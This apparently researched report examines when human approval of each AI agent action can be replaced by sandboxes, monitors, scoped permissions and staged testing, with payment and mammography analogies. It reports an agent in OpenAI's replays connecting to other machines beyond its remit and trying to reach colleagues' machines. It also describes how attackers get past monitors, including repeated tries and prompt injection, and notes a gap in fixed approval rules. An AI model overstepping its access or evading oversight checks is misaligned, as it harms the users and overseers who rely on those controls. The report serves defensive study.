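The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

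Singapore's framework addresses agents directly, but it is guidance, not law. IMDA says continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. It recommends approval at significant checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. Requiring approval for every email could bring back the frequent prompts that wear people down. IMDA therefore also recommends tracking how often and how quickly people respond to requests and override them, and blocking actions by default when no approver is available.

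| Rule | What it covers | Does a person have to approve each action or decision? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | A human must take part in each decision unless an exception applies |
| UK data protection law | The same kind of decision | Usually not, but people can obtain human intervention and contest the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, from 2027 and 2028 | No, people must be able to oversee, override and stop the system |
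| The same article's biometric rule | Remote biometric identification | Two people must verify each match, with exceptions |
| Singapore's framework | AI agents in organisations | Recommended for high-stakes and irreversible actions |

None of these rules requires a person to approve every shell command. Even where Article 22 requires a person to decide a claim, the agent could read hundreds of records and run many commands without approval before the official does so.

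### What can replace the click

Responsibility is the easiest function of an approval step to provide another way. Before an agent runs, an organisation can name the people who will answer for it, and it can then log what the agent does. This works only if those people control the permissions, backups and rules that affect the outcome. But a log can't replace consent, because it records an action without giving anyone a chance to refuse it.

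Advance consent can replace approval of each action if the user can describe the acceptable actions beforehand. If an important choice only becomes clear during the task and its result is hard to undo, the user still has to approve it.

The right to contest a decision can replace human review beforehand if the law allows it, the decision needs little discretion, and the affected person will learn of it while the damage can still be reversed. Passi and Singh warn that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through later work. By the time someone objects, reversing the original action may no longer be enough.

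In the branch clean-up, the programmer could authorise the agent in advance to delete any merged branch that the programmer created. Neither that authorisation nor the programmer's approval of each deletion can cover a colleague's branches, because that work belongs to the colleague. The team could instead notify the colleague a week before each deletion and keep a recoverable copy for a month. The colleague could then object, which the approval prompt never allowed them to do.

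## Which actions can lose their approval step first

Four properties of an action determine how much its approval step matters: whether someone can undo the action before a mistake does harm, how much the action can affect, whether other people bear the harm, and whether only the user knows the right answer. In the loss formula, the first three affect the loss from a miss. The fourth limits how well a monitor can perform, because a monitor can't look up a preference the user has never expressed.

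### What makes an action reversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, whoever restores it must be able to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An edit to a file under version control normally meets all three conditions, but an edit to live data may not. Suppose an agent changes a shop's stock figure from 40 to 400, and customers order 90 units before anyone notices. Correcting the number takes a second, but the shop still owes 50 units it doesn't have. Restoring the database from last night's backup would erase the record of those orders.

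Waghmare and Sufi ran experiments on small local files and databases. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the copy from before the agent's edit also erased that person's work. Merging the versions kept later edits to a different paragraph but left overlapping edits unresolved. In another test, removing a table the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but it also erased a row someone had since added.

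It is also hard to agree on which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 agent tools on a five-level scale from read-only to irreversible. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels and 67 were stricter. A team should therefore test whether it can undo an action before relying on a "reversible" label.

An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days but uses a table only for a quarterly report, a wrong deletion may become permanent before anyone notices. A mistake that takes down a website is more alarming, but someone will notice it within minutes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, because reverting a local file doesn't retract a software release that already contains the change.

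### Six actions in order

The table lists six actions, starting with the one that can lose its approval step first. It assumes that payments have a spending cap.

| Action | Undoing a mistake | What it can affect | Who bears the harm | Does only the user know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Nothing to undo unless the contents leave the machine | Very little by itself | Mostly the user | Rarely |
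| Edit code | Version control restores it | The project, until someone releases it | Mostly the user | Sometimes |
| Install a package | Removing it doesn't reverse what its code did | Everything the agent's account can reach | The user and their employer | Rarely |
| Make a payment | A refund, if the payee agrees | Money up to the cap | Mostly the user | Often |
| Send an email | Impossible once someone has read it | Anything the agent can attach | The user, the recipient and anyone the email discusses | Often |
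| Delete a production table | A backup, without the latest entries | Every customer of the service | Mostly other people | Sometimes |

Reading a file changes nothing, but the agent may later send out what it has read. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once the agent has read something, requires approval for actions that could send data to an unapproved destination. In records of successful attacks, the rule would have paused the attack in all 29 runs where they could identify the responsible action. A simpler rule that requires approval only for changes would have paused 18. The stricter rule caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, it required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the simpler rule.

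Editing code comes next because programmers can inspect and reverse the changes. Edits to files that control a live system are an exception, and they accounted for many of the monitor's misses in AmPermBench. A team should still check edits to any file whose changes take effect automatically.

Auto mode lets an agent install packages that the project already lists, but not packages the agent chooses itself, because attackers publish malicious packages under lookalike names. Willison points out that a listed package can also become malicious if the project doesn't pin it to a specific version, as happened with the library LiteLLM in March 2026. A person approving a familiar package name is unlikely to catch this. Installation can therefore lose its approval step if it runs in a sandbox that contains no passwords and has restricted network access.

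A payment can be hard to reverse, because a refund may arrive too late to buy the right ticket. A spending cap limits that loss, but a single email can disclose a confidential file to someone who will never delete it. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot before destructive local actions, but recommends human approval for irreversible external actions such as sending an email. An agent can still draft emails without approval.

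Deleting a production table should be the last action to lose its approval step. Restoring a backup loses whatever customers have entered since the backup was made, and those customers never agreed to the risk. Auto mode blocks production migrations (changes to the structure of a live database) by default, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A team can make the deletion safer by having the agent rename the table first, then deleting it a month later if nothing has broken.

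### What can replace approval of each action

A sandbox stops an action from reaching anything outside it, whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. It doesn't prevent damage to files inside it, or data leaks through a permitted destination, as in the attack on Claude Cowork.

A sandbox also lets a system run a command before deciding whether to keep its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that saves a snapshot, runs the command without network access, and records the files it changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts. A separate model reviews a short report of these effects. If the model rejects the effects, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. Reviewing effects helps because the same command can do different things. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary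 build files, but a project can define it to delete the source code.

On 682 tasks that each contained a danger, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, though its monitor ran on an OpenAI model here. In a second test, where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, Caper's rate of harm was 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for the others. It blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. But Caper can't take back an email or a payment, because a snapshot restores only what is inside the sandbox.

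Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do outside the sandbox. An agent with a read-only database account can't delete a table, even if it tries to follow an injected instruction to do so. But it can still read the wrong customer's records if the account covers them.

Training an agent to use less authority could supplement permission checks and sandboxes, but Tu and Tu (2026) say it doesn't replace them. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, they trained a small model this way, and the share of test runs in which it exceeded the authority its task required fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training runs on synthetic tasks.

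A spending cap limits the damage from a wrong purchase but doesn't prevent one. It has to cover total spending, because a limit of $50 per payment still allows a hundred payments of $50.

A delay gives someone time to cancel or undo an action. An email program might hold each message for ten minutes, and a server might keep deleted branches for a month. The delay only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. Holding an action also slows the agent down if its next step depends on the result.

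Approving a plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent changes anything, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans. But the plan may leave out an important detail, such as which branches the agent will count as old, and the agent may later depart from the plan.

Reviewing an agent's finished work replaces many small approvals with one. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing pages in auto mode, and engineers review the finished changes. This review can catch wrong prices before anyone publishes them. But it comes too late if the agent has already sent out a password, and the reviewer may not see actions that left no trace in the finished work.

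### Permission with a boundary

A user who clicks "always allow" for an email tool may be thinking of sending one brochure to one customer, but the permission usually covers every later email, including one that sends payroll records to a stranger. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a system that lets users set a narrower limit. It works with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services.

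ConLeash describes each action by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is, and whether the action reads, writes, deletes or runs something. An action runs without a prompt if all four fall within what the user has already allowed. For example, if the user lets an agent search the folder "project/sales", further searches there need no approval. A search of the user's home folder triggers a new request, in which the user can choose from wider limits.

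Users can also set absolute rules in plain language, such as "never send files outside the project to external recipients". ConLeash tracks sensitive data as the agent processes it, so compressing a file before emailing it doesn't get around the rule. A language model translates actions and rules into fixed categories, and ordinary logic then makes the decision. The logic is predictable, but the translation can be wrong, and it takes 4.7 seconds per action unless the system has prepared it in advance.

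ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps across 984 constructed sequences of actions. Li and colleagues determined the right decisions by simulating ConLeash's own rules, so the test mainly measures whether the language model translates correctly. It doesn't show that the boundaries match what users want.

They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 actions. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a boundary (95.5%), while auto mode blocked 6 (2.1%). In one such crossing, an agent with permission to work on one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode doesn't track these boundaries, and many crossings may have been harmless, so the 2.1% doesn't measure how often it blocks harmful actions. If every detected crossing led to a prompt, users would see an average of about 5.6 prompts per session.

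Sixteen people then compared ConLeash with ordinary permission prompts. Each did three tasks with each system, replayed from recordings of an agent. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, where that permission had a boundary, and in 13.3% with ordinary prompts, where it covered the whole tool. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of actions under permissions the participants had already given. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

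In three more tasks with a live agent, participants wrote 48 rules of their own, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them correctly. Some of the others were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

These results show that people will use narrower permissions if the prompt offers them. But Li and colleagues don't report whether participants refused more harmful actions, and one of the researchers moderated every session. Boundaries can bring the right requests to users' attention, but users still have to judge those requests well. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests that those rules sent them.

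### Which requests still reach a person

Some actions should be blocked without asking a person, because no answer would make them acceptable, while others should always require a person's approval. Claude Code applies the user's or organisation's fixed rules before it consults the monitor. Anthropic explains that a "deny" rule blocks an action and an "ask" rule requires a prompt even in auto mode. The monitor then applies its own rules, and a specific enough request can lift only some of its blocks.

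Auto mode also brings the user back after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate published in March 2026, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 reviewed actions. If a session reaches twenty blocks much sooner, the agent may be persisting with something harmful, or the monitor may lack information about the user's systems. Anthropic considers missing information the usual cause.

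A monitor gives weaker protection against an agent that keeps trying. If it stops 83% of harmful attempts and each decision is independent, it stops all of the first three attempts in 57% of cases. In the other 43%, at least one harmful action runs before the user hears about it.

The system also needs a default for when nobody answers. If an agent in auto mode tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal and refuses the command after two minutes without a reply. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further attempts immediately. This lets the agent continue with other work overnight.

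The remaining requests should be ones where the user's intent is unclear. In the branch clean-up, "Did you mean the copies on the server too?" is a better question than "Allow this command?", because the answer gives the agent information only the programmer has. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, but the agent still asks if the user's instructions explicitly call for it. A programmer who wants to decide about the server copies should therefore say so at the start.

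### Hard limits or a monitor's judgement

Willison argues that security should not be based on a monitor, because a monitor's decisions involve chance. An attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through, whereas rewording a request won't open a blocked network connection. After a researcher got past auto mode in August 2026, Willison agreed that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to passwords or home folders.

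The makers reply that people switch off restrictions that get in their way. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users turn restrictions off or write rules that allow almost everything. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped the checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

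Fixed rules also have gaps. A Claude Code rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push" does not catch a push if the agent puts an option between the two words. Restricting the agent's account on the server avoids this problem, because the server enforces the limit however the agent writes the command.

A team can combine a sandbox with a monitor. OpenAI advises users to add the folders and routine commands an agent needs to its sandbox, so that the monitor reviews fewer harmless requests. Claude Code can open network access for a single command. The agent names the addresses it needs, the monitor reviews them with the command, and the sandbox blocks every other address.

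Hard limits matter most for losses the user could not recover from, because even a monitor that is right 99 times in 100 can miss one. A monitor is more useful for smaller risks that depend on context, where a fixed rule would block too much ordinary work. To keep employees from turning the limits off, a company can set them centrally, as OpenAI does for its own staff. The company then has to correct bad rules quickly, because employees can't work around them.

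## How payments and cancer screening dropped a human check

Payment firms and hospitals considered removing a human check before the makers of coding agents did. In the EU, a payment firm can let some online purchases through without asking the customer for extra confirmation. In Sweden, a trial had one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms. Both set a limit in advance on the harm that still got through, and measured it.

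### Skipping the customer's confirmation

When someone in the EU pays online, their bank or other payment provider normally has to confirm their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. EU law calls this strong customer authentication. The provider must also show the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that payment.

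The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, lets a provider skip this step for low-risk payments. The provider's software must score each payment's risk in real time and find no warning sign, such as unusual spending, malware or a suspicious location. The provider's measured fraud rate must also be at or below a limit that depends on the amount:

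| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

This exemption does not cover payments above €500. For cards, the limit on fraud rates tightens most sharply between €250 and €500. A provider with fraud losses at exactly the permitted rate would lose an average of 13 cents on a €100 payment and 15 cents on a €250 payment, but only 5 cents on a €500 payment.

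A provider calculates its fraud rate for one type of remote payment by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of that type over 90 days. It must count fraud even if the money is later recovered, and it must include both authenticated and exempt payments.

The combined fraud rate can hide a problem with the exempt payments. Suppose customers authenticate 80% of a provider's card payments by value, with a fraud rate of 0.02%, and the other 20% are exempt, with a rate of 0.2%. The combined rate is 0.056%, so the provider may exempt payments of up to €250, even though the fraud rate is ten times as high among its exempt payments. The provider has to record the two rates separately, but the limit applies only to the combined rate.

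A provider whose fraud rate exceeds a limit must report this to its regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for that range of amounts. For example, a provider whose card fraud rate rises from 0.05% to 0.08% and stays there would lose the exemption for payments between €100 and €250 but keep it for smaller ones. To get it back, the provider must meet the limit for one quarter and show its regulator the evidence.

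Auditors must check the method, the model and the reported fraud rates every year. An external auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), a provider could use the exemption from the day the rules took effect only if its fraud rate was already below the limit.

### What happened to fraud

In the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, the risk-based exemption's share of remote card payments made without strong authentication rose from 26% in early 2022 to 31% in late 2024. Over the same period, the fraud rate on payments made under this exemption fell from 0.10% to 0.08% by value.

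It is harder to tell how much fraud the skipped step would have prevented. The fraud rate on all remote card payments in 2024 was 0.091%, close to the rate on the exempt ones. But the overall figure includes payments to sellers outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be mandatory and fraud is much more common. Providers also chose the exempt payments because they looked safe, so those payments should have had less fraud than average even without the exemption. Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had about twice the fraud rate of those with it, but the two groups contain different kinds of payments. A provider could measure the effect by randomly choosing which low-risk payments to authenticate.

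Under these limits, a provider with the average fraud rate for remote card payments could use the exemption only up to €100. For credit transfers, the average fraud rate is 0.001%, well below even the strictest limit, yet providers rarely use the exemption. The EBA and ECB suggest that providers may be putting security ahead of convenience. Providers also have a financial reason for caution, because they are liable for unauthorised payments when they use an exemption.

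EBA (2025) warns that new types of fraud often target exempt payments or trick customers into authenticating fraudulent ones. In 2024, 74% of credit transfer fraud by value came from payments that fraudsters had manipulated customers into making. Requiring customers to authenticate payments does little to stop this fraud, because a customer who believes a caller is from their bank may confirm whatever amount and payee the caller gives. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud.

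### Changes to the payment rules

Amendments in 2022 and 2023 left the limits for the risk-based exemption unchanged, but the EU is now replacing the wider rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states adopted their position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. In *PSD3 and PSR*, A&L Goodbody expects new technical standards to replace the 2018 ones and adjust the exemptions.

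Under the new regulation, a bank would have to refund a customer tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank, unless the bank had good reason to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence. If a customer raised their spending limit by app or phone, the higher limit would normally take effect four hours later. A fraudster on the phone could no longer persuade them to raise the limit and empty the account at once.

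The UK has relaxed a different exemption, the one for contactless payments. EU rules let customers tap a card for up to €50 without further authentication, but require it again after a set total or number of payments. Since 19 March 2026, UK providers with strong fraud controls have been able to choose their own contactless limit. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that a significant rise in fraud could indicate that payments no longer qualify for the exemption. The UK rule gives providers more freedom, but "significant" is a less definite trigger than two quarters above a published rate.

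### Taking one radiologist off most scans

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, so one can catch a cancer the other misses. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* explains that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes this hard to sustain in several countries.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce radiologists' work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software estimated each scan's risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also gave the radiologists decision support. The trial tested these changes together, so it can't show what would happen if a hospital removed one radiologist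 without giving the other this support.

The researchers' main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that missed them and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection and workload figures.

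| Outcome | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Hit rate (share of known cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Reading workload | Baseline | 44% lower |

Medical papers use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate, but in signal detection theory it means d′, a measure of how well readers tell cancer from healthy tissue. AI-supported readers had a slightly higher d′, about 3.0 compared with 2.8 for readers without AI, so they didn't find more cancers just by recalling more healthy women.

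AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening, and some might never have done any harm. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was beneficial. Still, the interval cancer rate is the stricter measure, because it directly counts the cancers that screening missed.

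### Showing that a new method is not much worse

Most trials test whether a new treatment is better than the old one. If such a trial finds no significant difference, the treatments may be equally good or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. If MASAI had enrolled only 1,000 women in each group, each group would probably have had only about two interval cancers, and almost any result could have been due to chance.

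MASAI instead tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning not worse than standard reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so to pass, the results had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of standard reading.

The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed because the upper end was below the 1.20 margin. With a 15% margin, the trial would have failed on the same data, so researchers must choose the margin before they see the results. Choosing it also means judging how much extra harm is acceptable in return for the benefits. A 20% increase in this trial would have meant about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

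ecancer, a cancer news site, reported the result as a 12% reduction in cancer diagnoses in the years after screening. That matches the observed ratio, but the confidence interval also includes no change and an increase of up to 18%. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is unlikely to cause many more interval cancers, and it leaves open whether it causes fewer.

When misses are rare, ruling out even a moderate increase requires a very large sample. This trial passed only narrowly despite its size. It recorded about 175 interval cancers. If they had been split evenly between the groups, the upper limit of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34 and the trial would have failed. To pass with an even split, it would have needed about 460 interval cancers, or roughly 280,000 women at the observed rates.

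MASAI also always kept at least one human reader, so its results can't justify reading by AI alone. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* modelled what might happen if AI read the scans alone. In the model, missed cancers fell from 144 to 85, but false positives rose substantially to 4,097, which raised concerns about the extra examinations. The simulation is much weaker evidence than the MASAI trial.

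### What made removal defensible

The payment rules count stolen money, and MASAI counted cancers that screening had missed. Neither relied on how often people approved payments or agreed with each other about scans. The limits were set before anyone knew whether a provider or the AI would meet them, which made a bad result harder to explain away.

Both also kept more human checking where the risk was greater. Customers still authenticate large or suspicious payments, and two radiologists still read the highest-risk scans. The size of a payment shows how much could be lost, but the AI's score in MASAI estimates how likely a scan is to show cancer. A score like that would not be enough to decide which agent actions need human approval, because an action that is very unlikely to do harm could still destroy a company's data.

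Only the payment rules withdraw the exemption automatically. MASAI supports adopting AI-supported reading, but a hospital that adopts it would need its own plan for noticing if the results got worse. It would also have to wait up to two years to count the interval cancers, while a payment provider can recalculate its fraud rate every quarter.

### Where agents differ

When a payment provider skips authentication, the customer has normally still chosen the purchase and clicked "pay". But if an agent's approval step is removed, the user may never see the action. The payment exemption is therefore a better model for an agent buying a ticket the user has already picked than for one that decides what to delete.

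Harm from agents is also harder to count than payment fraud or missed cancers. A cardholder can recognise a payment they didn't make, and a missed cancer often causes symptoms, but a programmer may never learn that an agent sent a confidential file to the wrong place. Even people who examine the same action may disagree about whether the user authorised it. An organisation that counts only reported incidents could measure a low rate of harm because nobody noticed the other incidents.

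Payments and mammograms are also much more uniform than an agent's tasks. The value of fraudulent payments can be added up in euros, and every woman in MASAI had the same kind of examination. A coding agent may edit a test file one minute and change a live database the next. If most of its actions are file edits, its overall rate of harm could be low even if its database changes often cause harm.

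Models change too fast for a trial on MASAI's schedule. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and its full results appeared in January 2026. Auto mode's rules changed substantially within months of its release, so a three-year trial would test a monitor that was replaced before the results appeared.

Attackers adapt to new safeguards, whereas tumours don't change their behaviour in response to a new screening method. In this respect agents are more like payments, where fraudsters look for exempt transactions. A single trial can't show that a safeguard will keep working against such opponents, which is a good reason to keep measuring, as the payment rules require. But those rules allow two quarters above the limit before a provider loses the exemption, while an attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used monitor could harm many users in a day.

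## What testing must show before approval is removed

The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare. Harmful agent actions may be rarer still, so a test of ordinary size would contain too few to estimate reliably how often a monitor misses them.

### How little a small test proves

Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real overreach comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (Wilson interval). The false-alarm rate is much more precise because harmless actions are plentiful. About 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 actions imply a true rate between 0.3% and 0.5%.

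A monitor that misses nothing in a test may still miss things in use. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of n harmful cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m that brings this chance down to 5%. For all but very small tests, a simple approximation works well:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's miss rate is below 5% requires at least 59 harmful test cases, all of them caught. A monitor with a 5% miss rate would catch all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. If the monitor misses one case, the test must include 93 cases, and if it misses two, 124.

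If one proposed action in 10,000 is harmful, agents have to propose about 590,000 actions to produce 59 harmful ones. A team whose agents propose 2,000 actions a day would need 295 days to collect that many, and someone would have to recognise each harmful action among thousands of harmless ones.

Good monitors can also fail such a test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 55% chance of catching all 59 cases, and one with a rate of 3% has a 17% chance. A team should plan for more than 59 cases, so that a monitor can miss a few and still pass.

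### 720 attacks without a success

In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried prompt injections on Claude Code and Codex in a study that Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as a success if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode.

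The 95% upper bound on the success rate depends on how independent the 720 attempts are. An agent that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it the next nine times, so ten attempts at one scenario don't count as ten separate tests. The bound is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent, and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same scenario, the 720 attempts provide as much evidence as 131 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.3%. Because no attempt succeeded, the results can't show which of these bounds is closest.

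These bounds apply only to attacks in the set. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. A real attacker could optimise against the current product.

The result also shows little about the monitor, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With the checks off, 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720. A monitor's effect is clearer in Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review.

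### A test programme

A team that wants to remove an approval step can gather evidence in stages, taking more risk only after the earlier stages have gone well. Each stage helps test particular premises of the argument for removal.

| Stage | Premises it tests |
|---|---|
| Run the monitor silently beside human approval | 2, on false alarms, delay and running costs |
| Fix the acceptable margin | Sets the pass mark for 2 and 5 |
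| Compare people and monitor on planted and natural harmful actions | 1 and 2, on hit rates, and 3, on shared misses |
| Let outsiders attack the monitor | 3, on flaws that affect many users, and 6 |
| Remove approval for a random share of sessions | 2, in real use, and 4, on consent |
| Audit a sample of allowed actions | 5, on the harm that remains |
| Apply a rule for restoring approval | 5 and 6, for as long as approval stays off |

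In a silent run, the monitor judges every request but blocks nothing, and people approve or refuse requests without seeing its decisions. Trębacz and colleagues did something similar when they measured how many user-approved requests Auto-review would also approve. The sample also needs to include requests that people refused. Suppose people refuse 300 of 10,000 requests and the monitor would block 50, with 20 requests in both groups. Someone then examines the 310 disagreements without knowing whether the person or the monitor approved each request. This review reveals both sides' false alarms and some of their misses, but not the harmful actions that both allowed. A silent run also can't show what the agent would have done after a block.

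Before anyone sees the results, the team should set a margin for how much worse than human approvers the monitor may be, as MASAI did with its 20% margin. The number of harmful cases needed depends on that margin and on how well the people perform. If hurried people miss 40% of harmful requests and the monitor misses 15%, about 50 cases for the people and 50 for the monitor give an 80% chance of showing that the monitor is better. If careful people and the monitor both miss 5%, and the team will accept at most 7% from the monitor, an 80% chance of showing that it meets this limit requires nearly 1,900 cases for each. Replacing an inattentive approver is therefore much easier to justify than replacing a careful one. For harm the team could not survive, no margin is small enough, and only a hard limit is adequate.

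### Planted and natural cases

Planted requests have to be rare, or people will start looking for them. If one request in 500 is planted, a team needs 150,000 requests to include 300 harmful ones. Fifty developers who each answer 100 requests a day would take 30 working days to answer that many. The approval prompt can display a dangerous command without running it, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

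Suppose the monitor misses 33 of the 300 and people stop 10 of those 33. People then catch about 30% of the monitor's misses, but the true share could be from 17% to 47%. Premise 3 is harder to test than premise 2 because only the monitor's misses count as evidence, and a better monitor leaves fewer of them.

Planted actions cover only the dangers that someone thought of, so the team also needs cases that arose naturally. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal environments in which a model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one miss, the model found that a resource had disappeared, connected to other machines under its owner's name without good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach colleagues' machines. Replays use realistic cases, but they are an easy test if the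 system's designers had those incidents in mind. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a wider mix of tests, including simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find weaknesses).

A team that tries several monitors and keeps the best one has to test it again on new cases, because its score was probably partly luck. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, compared three ways of running an agent on 80 tasks. They chose the best on half the tasks and settled on their claims before looking at the other half. With one model, adding a plan and a verification step produced three more successes in 80 runs of the first 40 tasks, a gain of 3.75 percentage points. The gain was zero on the other 40 tasks.

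Xu and colleagues count tasks, not repeated runs, as the independent units, and note that repeating the same tasks doesn't replace testing new ones. They add that finding no gain doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because 40 tasks are too few to rule out a real difference.

### What attackers can establish

Outside attackers should get the current version of the monitor and enough time to learn from its refusals. Their success rate doesn't estimate how often attacks will succeed in real use, because they choose which attacks to try. It is more useful to record how long the first successful attack took to find, what damage it would have done, and whether it works on other accounts.

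If two testers can get a password past the monitor in an afternoon, the team should assume that criminals can too, and keep passwords out of the agent's reach. If the testers still fail after a month, that is encouraging evidence that the monitor can stop attackers of similar skill. The testers should keep some of their attacks secret from the monitor's makers, as Apollo Research did.

### Removing approval for some sessions

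Only a trial in real use can show how people and agents behave once approval prompts are removed. Users may set longer tasks, and an agent may respond to a blocked action by trying a more harmful one. The team should first confirm that it can recover from the worst mistake the trial allows, for instance by restoring a database from its backup. It can then remove approval for a randomly chosen share of sessions and compare the harm in those sessions with the harm in the rest.

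Testing is slow because serious harm is rare. Suppose it occurs in one session in 1,000 with human approval and one in 2,000 with the monitor. A trial would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If serious harm were ten times rarer in both groups, the trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each. Large developers can run such trials, but most customers can't.

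Assigning individual sessions at random puts the same users in both groups, which balances out differences in skill. But someone who sees no approval prompts in the morning may read the afternoon's prompts differently. Assigning whole teams avoids this, though it leaves fewer independent units to compare.

Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. These customers may already have been more productive, but if auto mode causes some of the increase, it also gives agents more chances to do harm. Testers should therefore count harm per piece of finished work as well as per session. They can test premise 4 by asking users afterwards whether they would have refused any action that ran, because users may not have wanted an action even if it was safe, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

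### Auditing what the monitor allowed

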